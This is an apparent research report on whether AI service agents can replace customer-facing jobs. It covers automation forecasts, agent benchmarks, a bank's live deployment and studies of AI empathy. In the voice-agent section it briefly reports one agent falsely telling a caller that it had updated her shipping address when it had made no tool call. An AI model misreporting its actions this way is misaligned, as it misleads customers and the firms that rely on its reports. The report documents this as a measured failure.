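# Can AI replace service jobs built on social interaction? Machine competence and customer acceptance

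## What social work is and when a machine can replace it

Much paid work consists of dealing with other people. Call-centre staff answer complaints, debt collectors press for payment, recruiters interview applicants, and counsellors support people in distress. In this report, "social work" means all work of this kind, not only the welfare profession. For decades computers could do only small parts of it, such as reading out a bank balance over the phone. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold an open-ended conversation in writing or aloud. Companies now use them to build AI service agents, which talk with customers and can also act for them, for instance by issuing a refund.

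Whether such systems will replace service workers depends on customer acceptance and cost as well as technology, though much of the debate considers only the technology. A caller may refuse to talk to a machine that could have helped her, and a firm may find that a capable machine costs more than it saves.

### Tasks, jobs and three things AI can do to them

A social-interaction task is work done by dealing directly with another person, such as calming an angry passenger, persuading a debtor to pay, interviewing an applicant, or advising a couple on a mortgage. Economists usually measure how much of this a job contains with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on the skills and abilities they require. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used four of these ratings to measure social intelligence: social perceptiveness (noticing how others react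 and understanding why), negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, which includes emotional support.

A job is a bundle of tasks, and few jobs are purely social. A hotel receptionist calms a guest whose room isn't ready, but also takes payments and updates the room list. So a machine can do some of a job's tasks without replacing the worker. Substitution means that an AI system does a task a worker used to do. Assistance means that the worker keeps the task and the system helps, for example by suggesting replies during a call. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours that follows when machines have taken over enough tasks and demand for the service doesn't grow enough to make up for it.

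The difference between substitution and assistance already matters. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide displacement in US payroll data, but did find declines among young workers, concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI as a substitute for human work. Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, cite research in which an AI assistant that predated ChatGPT made customer service agents 14% more productive, with novices gaining the most. They also point out that when a tool lets beginners do a job adequately, more people compete for it. This happened to taxi drivers, who no longer profited from knowing the streets once satellite navigation was available, and whose hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered a city.

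Assistance may also be a step toward replacement. The first electric street lamps each had their own switch, which made a lamplighter's work so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Then substations took over the switching and the occupation dwindled. Frey and Osborne also use the lamplighters to show that asking which of a job's tasks a machine can perform is an unreliable way to judge whether the job is safe. No machine could carry a ladder and climb a post, but engineers made the climbing unnecessary. Similarly, when an airline lets passengers rebook a cancelled flight in an app, they no longer need to talk to an agent, even though nobody has automated the agent's half of the conversation.

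### Buying a result and buying a person

A relational service here means one whose value depends partly on a human providing it. For someone who sees a therapist every week, or a regular at a small restaurant whose owner knows her by name, the other person is part of what they are buying. By contrast, a man who calls his phone company because it billed him twice only wants his money back, and he would not have called if the company had corrected the bill itself.

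One rough test is whether customers would miss the person if the result were the same. They would not for a refund and would for therapy, but many services fall in between. A financial adviser, for example, sells both a portfolio and the reassurance that someone sensible is looking after it. Habit also makes the test harder to apply. Self-service checkouts showed how many shoppers who were used to a friendly cashier had only wanted to pay.

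In other services, the human relationship is an effective means to another end. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne suggest that the trust in a personal relationship helps. The patient is there for her health, so she might not object to a machine that could persuade her equally well. Whether a machine could do so is a question of competence. A therapist's client, however, may object even to an equally competent machine, and better technology might not remove that objection.

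### Why economists thought this work was safe

In 2013, *The Future of Employment* named social intelligence as one of three engineering bottlenecks to automation, along with creative intelligence and the perception and handling of objects. Computers struggled to recognise natural emotion in real time, and struggled more to respond to it sensibly. Limiting the interaction to typed text didn't help much. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held since 1990, judges chatted with a program and a person at the same time and had to tell which was which. The programs had so far failed to convince them. *The Future of Employment* attributed this to the large amount of common-sense knowledge that people have and find hard to put into words, and concluded that computers were unlikely to replace workers in occupations involving complex social intelligence within a decade or two.

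To turn this into numbers, Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, with the help of machine-learning researchers, as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on nine O*NET ratings, including the four social ones. The classifier gives each occupation a score *f* and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), so that a score of zero means even odds. Applied to 702 occupations, the method put 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning a probability above 0.7. The results for jobs that involve dealing with people are more mixed than the paper's reputation would suggest:

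| Occupation | Probability of computerisation, 2013 estimate |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.97 |
| Bill and account collectors | 0.95 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0.94 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Travel agents | 0.099 |
| Mental health counsellors | 0.0048 |

Evidently the bottleneck did not protect everyone who talks to customers. The paper attributes this to some interactive jobs, such as telemarketing, requiring little social intelligence. That is plausible for a worker reading from a script, but less convincing for waiters, whose job the researchers had themselves labelled as not automatable before the classifier rated it as automatable. The probabilities are best read as measuring how closely an occupation's ratings resemble those of jobs that a group of experts thought, in 2013, a machine could do.

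Evidence from the labour market seemed to point the same way. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming measured how far a job depends on social skills by averaging four O*NET ratings (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness). He found that jobs in the upper half of that measure grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all US jobs between 1980 and 2012, while jobs heavy in mathematics but light on social contact shrank by 3.3 points. A shortage of mathematically trained workers probably does not explain that decline, because it should have raised wages in those jobs sharply. They rose by only about 5.9% in real terms, against roughly 26% in jobs that demanded both kinds of skill.

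Deming also compared two generations of workers at ages 25 to 33. People who scored one standard deviation higher on sociability were 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time in the older generation and 3.0 points more likely in the younger one, which reached those ages between 2004 and 2012.

Deming's explanation for the trend was partly technological. Reading other people relies on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state its rules, so programmers can't write those rules down. It also takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone is thinking from their behavior. Deming added that social interaction had proved hard to automate "at least so far".

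His findings are limited as evidence about service jobs today for two reasons. First, his formal model is about colleagues. In it, social skills raise wages because they make it easier for team members to divide up work, and he extends the idea to customers only in passing. Second, his data come from decades when no machine could hold a conversation, so they show what employers would pay for social skills when only people could supply them.

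### How the line moved

Language models got around the problem of tacit knowledge because nobody has to write the rules down. The models learn patterns from large amounts of human text, and further training on people's feedback improves their answers. By October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading system, Frey and Osborne had changed their minds about the social tasks they "deemed non-automatable in 2013". Their new rule of thumb was that a machine can potentially do any task a worker can do remotely. They expected many occupations without face-to-face contact to disappear, including telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents. Ten years earlier, their model had put the probability of automation for travel agents at about one in ten.

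On this view, people would keep the work done in person. Language models have no bodies, and much trust still depends on meeting face to face. When venture capital investors had to work remotely during the pandemic, they relied on existing networks and on partners they already knew. The reappraisal also distinguished transactional dealings from long-standing relationships. GPT-4 and its contemporaries were prone to hallucination (making things up), and few firms would risk a valued client on such a system. Amazon, for example, gave big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for smaller contracts that might not otherwise have been worth the time.

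Whether a service is delivered remotely helps predict where a machine could be used, but it is a poor guide to whether customers want one. A client may care a great deal who is on the screen in video therapy, while many supermarket shoppers are happy to do without a face-to-face cashier.

There is also reason to doubt that the new line will last. Economists once separated routine tasks, which computers could do, from non-routine ones, which they couldn't. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that pattern recognition already let computers do some non-routine tasks. They moved the line to social intelligence, where it stayed for about ten years. In 2023 they again expected progress to slow, arguing that training data and computing power could not grow much further and that language models might be close to their upper bound. That forecast has not held up well. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady,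 Dunson and Barr (2026) judge that advances since then have narrowed or eliminated many of the original bottlenecks, and they cite research in which AI systems approach or exceed human performance at interpreting and responding to emotional cues.

Some economists no longer assume that there are fixed limits to what machines can do. They assume that machines will gradually take over more human tasks, in no predictable order, a process they call task encroachment. Their case rests partly on the poor record of past predictions and partly on the fact that a machine need not do a task the way a person does. Diagnostic software, for example, can spot a disease by comparing one image with many thousands of others, without anything like a doctor's judgement. The claim that diagnosis requires judgement was therefore a poor guide to whether a machine could do it, and the same may be true of the claim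 that complaint handling requires empathy. Still, the failure of past predictions doesn't prove that no limit exists, or show how soon machines will take over particular tasks. Customers may also prefer a person for some work, however good the machine becomes.

In a 2026 podcast episode, Deming revised his view of what machines can do and accepted that AI already reads emotions in faces better than people do. He still expects social skills to gain value, because relationships rest on a deep personal context that people have to build one relationship at a time. If he is right, this would help family doctors and long-serving account managers much more than call-centre workers, who talk to strangers for a few minutes each and never hear from most of them again.

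### Three conditions for displacement

AI can replace workers in service jobs built on social interaction only if it can do the task, customers accept it, and the firm gains by using it.

The 47% estimate covers only whether machines could do the work. *The Future of Employment* explicitly left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance, though its own historical examples show how much these can matter. Eighteenth-century manufacturers at first mechanised cotton production only in Britain, because wages there were high compared with the cost of machines. Airships could carry passengers, but the public rejected them after the Hindenburg disaster.

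A woman phones an online shop because a £60 parcel has not arrived. The AI service agent has to make out what she is saying over a bad line, find the order, check the courier's record, apply the refund rules and pay the money, all while managing her irritation. It fails if it apologises gracefully but doesn't pay a refund she is due, or if it pays one the rules don't allow.

The customer also has to be willing to deal with the machine. Otherwise, she might repeat "agent" until a person picks up, or hang up and shop elsewhere. She wants her £60 rather than company, so she will probably tolerate a machine that pays promptly. If it keeps redirecting her without paying, she may well demand a person next time.

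The shop compares the cost of a worker's time with the cost of the system. Besides the system's price, it must count wrongly paid refunds, customers lost to bad calls, and calls that staff end up finishing. It might sensibly automate her call but have a person answer calls from its largest trade buyer, even if the machine could handle both.

Even if all three conditions hold for calls like hers, jobs may survive. Take a hypothetical call centre with 100 workers who each take 50 calls a day, 5,000 in all. If an AI service agent settles 40% of them, the remaining 3,000 are enough work for 60 people. But the AI settles the easy calls, and if the rest last a quarter longer on average, the centre needs 75 workers. If quick answers also encourage customers to call a third more often, the staff must handle 4,000 of these longer calls a day, and the centre needs all 100 workers again.

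## Holding a conversation and resolving the request

To get the woman with the missing parcel her £60, an AI service agent has to complete a series of steps, most of which she never notices. It can fail at any of them, and tests from 2026 show fairly clearly which ones cause the failures.

### From a request to a refund

The agent first needs her request as text. She types it in a chat window, but on the phone, software has to transcribe her speech. The agent then asks for details such as her name and email address and checks them against the shop's records to avoid paying a refund to a stranger. It can apply the refund rules and give her an answer only after this check.

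The language model at the centre of most such systems only produces text. To fetch a record or pay money, it writes a tool call, a short structured instruction that names a function and the values to use, such as the order number and amount for a £60 refund. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then makes another call or answers the customer. The shop therefore limits what the agent can do by choosing which functions to connect. Without a refund function, the agent can explain the refund policy but can't issue a refund.

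*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) singles out the tool calls that change a firm's records, because a mistaken refund or cancellation may be expensive to undo. The sequence of these calls also matters, because an agent that cancels a pending order can no longer change the items in it.

A short policy fits in the prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation begins. But a bank's rules may fill hundreds of documents, and then the agent has to search for the right ones while the customer waits. The agent also needs to recognise when it can't settle the matter and should pass the customer to a person.

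### Testing the whole chain

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test that covers all these steps except speech. Sierra, a company that sells AI service agents, developed it, and other researchers now use it widely. The agent receives a written policy, a set of tools and the database of an imaginary shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see, for instance to move to an earlier flight. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The program doesn't score politeness, but according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), it does check that the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed.

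Sierra has extended the test twice, according to its researcher Victor Barres. In June 2025, τ²-bench let the customer act as well, so in mobile-phone support the agent has to talk customers through steps on their own phones. In March 2026, τ³-bench added banking and spoken conversations.

The same model can handle the same request differently each time, so testing it once reveals little about its consistency. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, pass^k for that task is *p*^*k*. An agent that gets a task right 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to get the task right 98.7% of the time.

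The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. That may suit a programmer, who can throw away bad drafts, but not a shop, where eight attempts serve eight different customers with the same problem.

For a whole test, researchers average pass^k over the tasks, so the result depends on how failures are spread across them. Two agents that each get 90% of conversations right can therefore have different scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other has a pass^8 of 90%. Both fail the same number of customers, but the firm can learn which requests the second agent fails and send those to staff from the start.

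### Written requests

Text agents have improved greatly since 2024. The most recent airline, retail and phone-support scores below come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the test for Japanese. The banking test comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the short policy with roughly 700 interlinked documents. The latest banking score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

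| Written requests | System tested | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and airline | GPT-4o (2024) | under 50% |
| Airline, in Japanese | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 90.7% |
| Retail, in Japanese | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 84.5% |
| Phone support, in Japanese | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 99.4% |
| Banking | Best system in March 2026 | 25.5% |
| Banking | Qwen3.8 Max (listed December 2026) | 51.3% |

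Some of the remaining failures on the older tasks come from flaws in the tasks themselves. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks had no solution, or no single right one. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. Six of the English airline tasks needed repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.8% of those six and 95.1% of the rest, so the six account for about two thirds of its failures.

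A second fault inflated the scores of weak models. The scoring software left out attempts in which a model kept returning empty or malformed output. When Yano and colleagues counted these as failures, the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

Even a sound average can hide inconsistency. Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent completes the same task in all eight attempts. An average success rate of 84.5% in retail is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 26% to 84.5%. In 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

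Banking is harder, partly because the agent has to search for the right documents. But even with those documents already in the prompt, the best models in the original study completed only about 40% of the tasks, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). Most firms have internal rules that no model saw in training, so the banking scores are probably a better guide than the airline scores to how an agent would do in an unfamiliar company. The banking scores have, however, doubled in about nine months.

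In retail, much of the trouble comes from requests that change, have several parts or depend on a condition. Chen and colleagues ran each of 114 tasks four times with Google's Gemini 3.5 as the agent, and counted a task as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They looked at 61 tasks in which the agent had to reconcile several demands. It passed 4 of the 10 in which the customer changed her request when asked to confirm it, 8 of the 15 that involved several orders or changes, and 11 of the 17 that included a fallback, such as an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund if not. It did better when it had to find a missing detail in the records, passing 9 of 11.

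More caution doesn't reliably solve this. Chen and colleagues added a step in which the model re-examined complicated requests before changing any record. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent, passes on the 61 difficult tasks rose from 48 to 53, but passes on all 114 fell from 96 to 89. The paper suggests that routine tasks dilute the benefit, but its totals imply that passes on the other 53 tasks fell from 48 to 36. With Gemini 3.5, results on those 53 tasks hardly changed, so the drop may be specific to GPT-5.5.

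All these scores also depend on which model plays the customer. When Chen and colleagues kept Gemini 3.5 as the agent but used a newer model as the customer, passes rose from 67 to 89 out of 114. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. Differences of a few points between leading models therefore mean little, but the rise in scores since 2024 is much too large to be explained by changes in the simulated customer.

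### Requests by phone

Many phone agents are chains of three programs, which engineers call a cascade. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it out. The firm can use any text model, but the model receives only a transcript, including any mistakes, and each stage adds delay. Speech-to-speech models take in sound and produce sound directly. Many are also full duplex, meaning they can listen while they talk and so can respond when a caller interrupts.

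*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 voice systems in simulated calls about flights, IT support and healthcare staffing. Speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1 for turn-taking (speaking neither too early nor too late), while cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to respond when they had to call a tool. Two other cascades averaged less than 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks.

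However, the share of conversations with a policy violation was 24.6 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models than for the other systems, perhaps partly because they finished more calls and so had more chances to break policy. None of the 12 systems was consistent. The most consistent, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 from February 2026, met the accuracy standard at least once in five attempts on 71% of the scenarios, but its pass^5 was 28%.

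Accents and noise affected cascades most. A French accent reduced the share of tasks that cascades completed by 10 points on average, and by 17 points for the worst system, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly less accurate. With café noise added, the average loss was 19 points for cascades and no more than 5 for speech-to-speech models.

Speech-to-speech models are still not reliable for every caller. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned Sierra's retail, airline and telecom tasks into simulated phone calls and tested three such models, released between December 2025 and February 2026. In retail, a range of accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. Averaged over the three models, accents lowered scores by 10 points, interruptions and other natural turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. These figures are rough because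 the accents were synthetic, but *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) also found that real accents, emotion and noise cause speech recognition failures that tests on clean recordings miss. *μ-Bench* (Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues) reports that no supplier of speech recognition does best in all the languages that Sierra supports.

A phone agent also has to distinguish interruptions from sounds that need no response, such as "mm-hmm", a sneeze or a remark to someone else in the room. In calls with realistic noise and turn-taking, OpenAI's model reacted fastest, in 0.90 seconds, and always responded to callers, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response. xAI's model ignored 57% of them but talked over the caller about 84 times in every 100 turns. Google's model failed to answer nearly a third of what callers said.

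GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text. The voice models completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and a clear line, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Most of the gap appeared even on a clear line, so mishearing can't fully explain it. Two raters examined 91 failed calls and attributed 29 to the agent's faulty reasoning and 26 to its mishearing. In one call, the agent told the customer that it had updated the shipping address, although it had made no tool call.

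The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Models got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, which prevented every later step. Similarly, Bogavelli and colleagues found that cascades that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. One wrong character in a booking code barely affects the usual measures of transcription, but it prevents the system from finding the booking.

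Voice agents have improved a lot since those models came out. Sierra's *τ-voice* page lists the best score as 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, after xAI released a voice model that reasons explicitly. By mid-November 2026, Phonic 1 led Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with 79.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. The November figures come from a newer version of the test, and GPT-Live-1 ran with its own settings, as Artificial Analysis notes, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the best voice systems are now much closer to text agents.

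One reason is that voice systems can now divide the work between two models. A voice model can't pause to reason for as long as a text model can, because a caller who hears nothing for ten seconds may think the line is dead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes a voice model that can hand reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. *One model talks another one thinks* explains that the two models share the context of the conversation but run separately, so OpenAI can connect newer reasoning models as they come out. GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% with Astra and 59.3% with the cheaper Sol model on a lower reasoning setting. Many of the remaining errors on phone calls therefore seem to come from the reasoning.

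Voice agents can do much better on simple errands. Artificial Analysis also asks people to talk to voice agents, for example to book a dental appointment. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live finished with the correct tool calls in 93.2% of these conversations, but it completed only 30.1% of the harder simulated customer-service tasks. A firm whose callers mostly want appointments could reasonably use a voice agent that can't handle a request involving three orders and a fallback.

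### Five agents at a bank

The best evidence from real customers comes from Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that the bank built and tested on live traffic, with the most detail on the one that answers customers who ask where their new card is.

Engineers turned the bank's instructions for human staff into a step-by-step routine for the agent. The agent greets the customer, fetches the tracking data and compares it with the expected delivery date. It then asks questions that depend on the address, such as whether the building has a concierge, and offers a new card if it can't solve the problem. Its three tools look up the customer's profile, check the delivery and reissue the card. It keeps what it has learned in a scratchpad so that it doesn't repeat lookups.

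The engineers left as little as possible to the model's judgement. When a task always needed two lookups, they combined the lookups in a single tool so that the model couldn't do them in the wrong order. They also made every action safe to repeat. If the model sends a second request for a new card because the first may not have gone through, the customer still gets only one card. The agent passes the conversation to a person when the request falls outside its routine, it can't get the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its answer.

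The earliest version could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff. Across ten later versions, the team added the routine, the tracking tools, a way to detect frustration and the power to reissue cards. It compared versions in A/B tests, in which different customers get different versions over the same period, starting each with 1% of traffic. The table shows the gains for all five agents in percentage points. Self-service means the customer's problem was resolved without a human.

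| Agent | Change in self-service | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction relative to human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

The satisfaction measure is a net promoter score. Customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company, and the score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. If 1% of customers switch from critic to enthusiast, the score rises by two points, so a gain of 37 points could come from fewer than a fifth of customers changing their minds.

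The card-delivery result suggests that an agent's authority to act matters a great deal, since a customer whose card is lost wants a new one more than an explanation. The result doesn't prove this, because the team also changed several other things. The starting point was low too, because the earlier agent couldn't act and almost any agent that could would have done better.

The self-service column matters more for jobs than the satisfaction column. Self-service gains were small except in card delivery, and one agent's self-service figure fell slightly because of technical failures. The paper reports changes rather than levels, so we can't tell from it how many conversations still end up with staff.

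The comparison with human experts probably favors the AI agents, because the staff receive the customers the agents couldn't help, many of whom are presumably harder to please. Even so, the agents do much worse than the staff in debt management, where an agent has to simulate repayment plans and respond with some tact.

Keeping such a system working takes continued effort. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the system stopped looking up customers' details before answering because its instructions didn't include that step. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers.

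### Work that needs a body

In all these tests, everything the agent needs is in a database, a document or the customer's own words. Much of what a hotel receptionist needs is in none of these. She sees that a guest is limping and offers a room near the lift. She notices which family has been waiting longest. When someone points at a suitcase and says "that one", she knows which he means and can pick it up.

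Technology can supply some of this without a robot. A customer can photograph a damaged parcel, and a camera can show an agent the queue. Firms can also remove the need for the encounter, as engineers removed the lamplighter's need to climb. A hotel guest who checks in and unlocks his room with his phone doesn't need to visit the desk. The need for someone physically present therefore protects a receptionist's job only while the hotel has a reason to keep the desk.

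Commercial service robots have mostly done narrow jobs. Wheeled machines carry dishes to restaurant tables and towels to hotel rooms, but a person usually loads them and someone else unloads them. They save staff a lot of walking but replace rather little of their interaction with guests.

The Henn na Hotel in Japan opened in 2015 with robot receptionists and porters. By early 2019 it had retired more than half of its 243 robots, partly because they made extra work for the staff. One in-room assistant kept waking a guest because it mistook his snoring for a request. A 2026 voice model would probably handle the snoring better, but it wouldn't help the robot porters, which could reach only some of the rooms, so a hotel in late 2026 could have a very capable voice system at its front desk and still need staff to carry bags.

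### Which improvements matter most

Reliability matters most, because it determines how much a firm can safely let an agent do. The shop might accept occasional mistakes over £60 parcels, but a bank could hardly let an agent change mortgages if it completes only half of its test tasks. Improvements may also spread quickly from one industry to another. In *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributes 94.8% of voice agents' failures to general conversational skills rather than knowledge of a particular business. The banking results are a reason for caution, however, since agents there fail at finding and applying the firm's own rules.

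The agent's authority to act comes next, and the firm largely controls it. Nubank's experience suggests that a firm whose agent can only talk could gain a lot by connecting it to the right tools.

A voice model's manner seems to matter mainly when the task is easy. Artificial Analysis asks people which of two unnamed voice models they preferred after completing the same errand with both. In November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal reasoning setting had the highest preference rating, although it completed only 26.2% of the simulated customer-service tasks. Phonic 1 completed three times as many but ranked well below it. People may well choose the more pleasant voice when they only want to book a dentist appointment, but they would probably choose differently after it had cancelled the wrong order.

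Memory across contacts is the hardest ability to judge because researchers have hardly measured it. Sierra's tests treat each conversation as a separate case, and the software company Salesforce acknowledges that its benchmark leaves out long-term memory and customers' preferences. A note of the last call is probably enough to help a stranger with a missing parcel. Memory would matter far more to a client who doesn't expect to explain the business again to an account manager who has known it for ten years.

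## Recognising feelings and offering support

A test such as τ-bench can measure whether a customer got her refund, but not whether she felt better afterwards. That hardly matters for a missing parcel, but counsellors, carers and crisis-line volunteers spend much of their day dealing with other people's feelings. A system that handled only their paperwork would leave most of the job undone.

### Three meanings of empathy

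People use "empathy" to mean detecting what someone feels, replying in a way that helps, or caring about the person. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody defines the word differently. He and his co-authors want researchers to use narrower terms, so it is clear which ability a claim about machine empathy refers to.

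Researchers can test the detection of feelings by asking people what they feel and checking whether someone else can work it out from their words, face or voice. They can test a reply by asking the recipient whether it helped or, more convincingly, by measuring weeks later whether she is less depressed. Caring is harder to test because a person who cares and a person who pretends to may use the same words, so researchers can't tell them apart from a transcript. They can still measure whether the recipient believes that someone cares, and how much that belief is worth to her.

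In the experiment behind *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to comfort a language model that played someone with realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and they did better when a language model coached them. This gap between feeling empathy and expressing it suggests that a machine that feels nothing might still reply well. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, though they also see serious pitfalls.

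### Separating the words from the label

A supportive message can help because of what it says and because of who sent it. To separate these effects, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (*AI can help people feel heard*, 2024) asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each participant received a reply written by a person or by a chatbot older than GPT-4o. The researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, which of the two had written it.

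The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI detected their emotions better. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to the same kind of reply when they think a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect held across several language models and for short and long replies. It came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, where it presumably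 matters most whether the writer can feel anything. Because no person wrote any of the replies, the studies measure the effect of the AI label but can't show whether humans or AI write better replies.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared a January 2024 version of GPT-4 with people expected to be good at responding compassionately. Across four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the better reply.

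In the third experiment, which had 247 participants, the human replies came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Without labels, GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers', and readers preferred them 74% of the time. Honest labels cut the lead by more than half, to 0.38 points, and lowered the preference to 62%.

This is weaker evidence about crisis work than it sounds. The readers were not the people in distress, and the volunteers, who normally talk to callers by phone, had to write a single message to someone who could not answer. The volunteers' replies scored no better than those of laypeople the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing.

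### Newer models and live conversations

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose whether to receive a reply from a person or from an AI, always honestly labelled. In the first three studies, they chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received higher than the human ones.

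The size of that gap depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate assistants wrote them, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The lead was only 0.18 points in a study that used the best replies from Ovsyannikova's laypeople and crisis volunteers. That study also used the older GPT-4 replies, which may explain some of the difference, but much of the AI's reported advantage probably reflects how poorly the average person writes to a stranger in trouble.

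In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used five-minute live text chats instead of single messages. Participants discussed something that had recently happened to them with either another participant or an AI (GPT-4o, or Claude Opus 4.6 in a second experiment). They first said which kind of partner they wanted. The researchers then assigned one at random and told them which kind it was.

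Only people who had asked for the AI gave it clearly better ratings. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI found it no more empathic than others found their human partners, although they were somewhat more satisfied with the chat. The AI's messages were equally empathic for both groups, according to a language model that coded them, so the difference came from how people received them.

Between 63% and 76% of participants initially chose the AI, the opposite of what Wenger and colleagues found. The alternative was a live conversation with a stranger, and those who chose the AI expected it to judge them less. Experience then changed preferences. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70% would choose it for a future conversation about their feelings, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users, daily conversations shifted preferences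 from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Reluctance to confide in machines may therefore fade with use.

There is much less evidence on speech, where tone and timing matter as well as words. In *Sympatheia* (2026), listeners rated how well spoken replies from seven voice systems suited the user's emotion. The test included no human replies, so it can't show whether any of these systems comforts a caller as well as a person would. It also didn't test whether the systems could detect emotion, because the users asked their questions in a neutral voice and the researchers specified the emotion.

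### How a better reply can be worth less

Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, argues that people value empathy partly because the sacrifice it involves signals that the person will probably help again. A friend who listens at two in the morning, for example, gives up sleep to do it. A machine can produce the same sentences with almost no effort, so the recipient learns nothing from them about who will support her in future. She may therefore value them less overall, even if they comfort her more than her friend's words.

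Effort alone doesn't explain the penalty, however. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies thought the AI had put *more* effort into its replies than the humans had. But people seem to give more credit for effort when a person makes it. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra points of perceived empathy for a human reply and only 0.59 for an AI reply.

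If Perry is right, the penalty should be largest where people expect the relationship to continue. A bereaved man may want to know that his sister, or a counsellor he has seen for a year, will be there next month. Like Deming's argument about personal context, this would protect the jobs of counsellors with long-term clients more than those of call-centre staff who soothe strangers.

The label experiments also suggest a risk for workers who use AI as an assistant. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found identical advice less empathic when it was labelled as coming from a doctor working with AI than from a doctor alone. The combined label did no better than a label naming only AI. Rubin and colleagues also found that participants felt less supported when they suspected a human of using AI. A counsellor could therefore lose much of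 the advantage of being human if her clients think AI drafts her messages, even if the messages improve.

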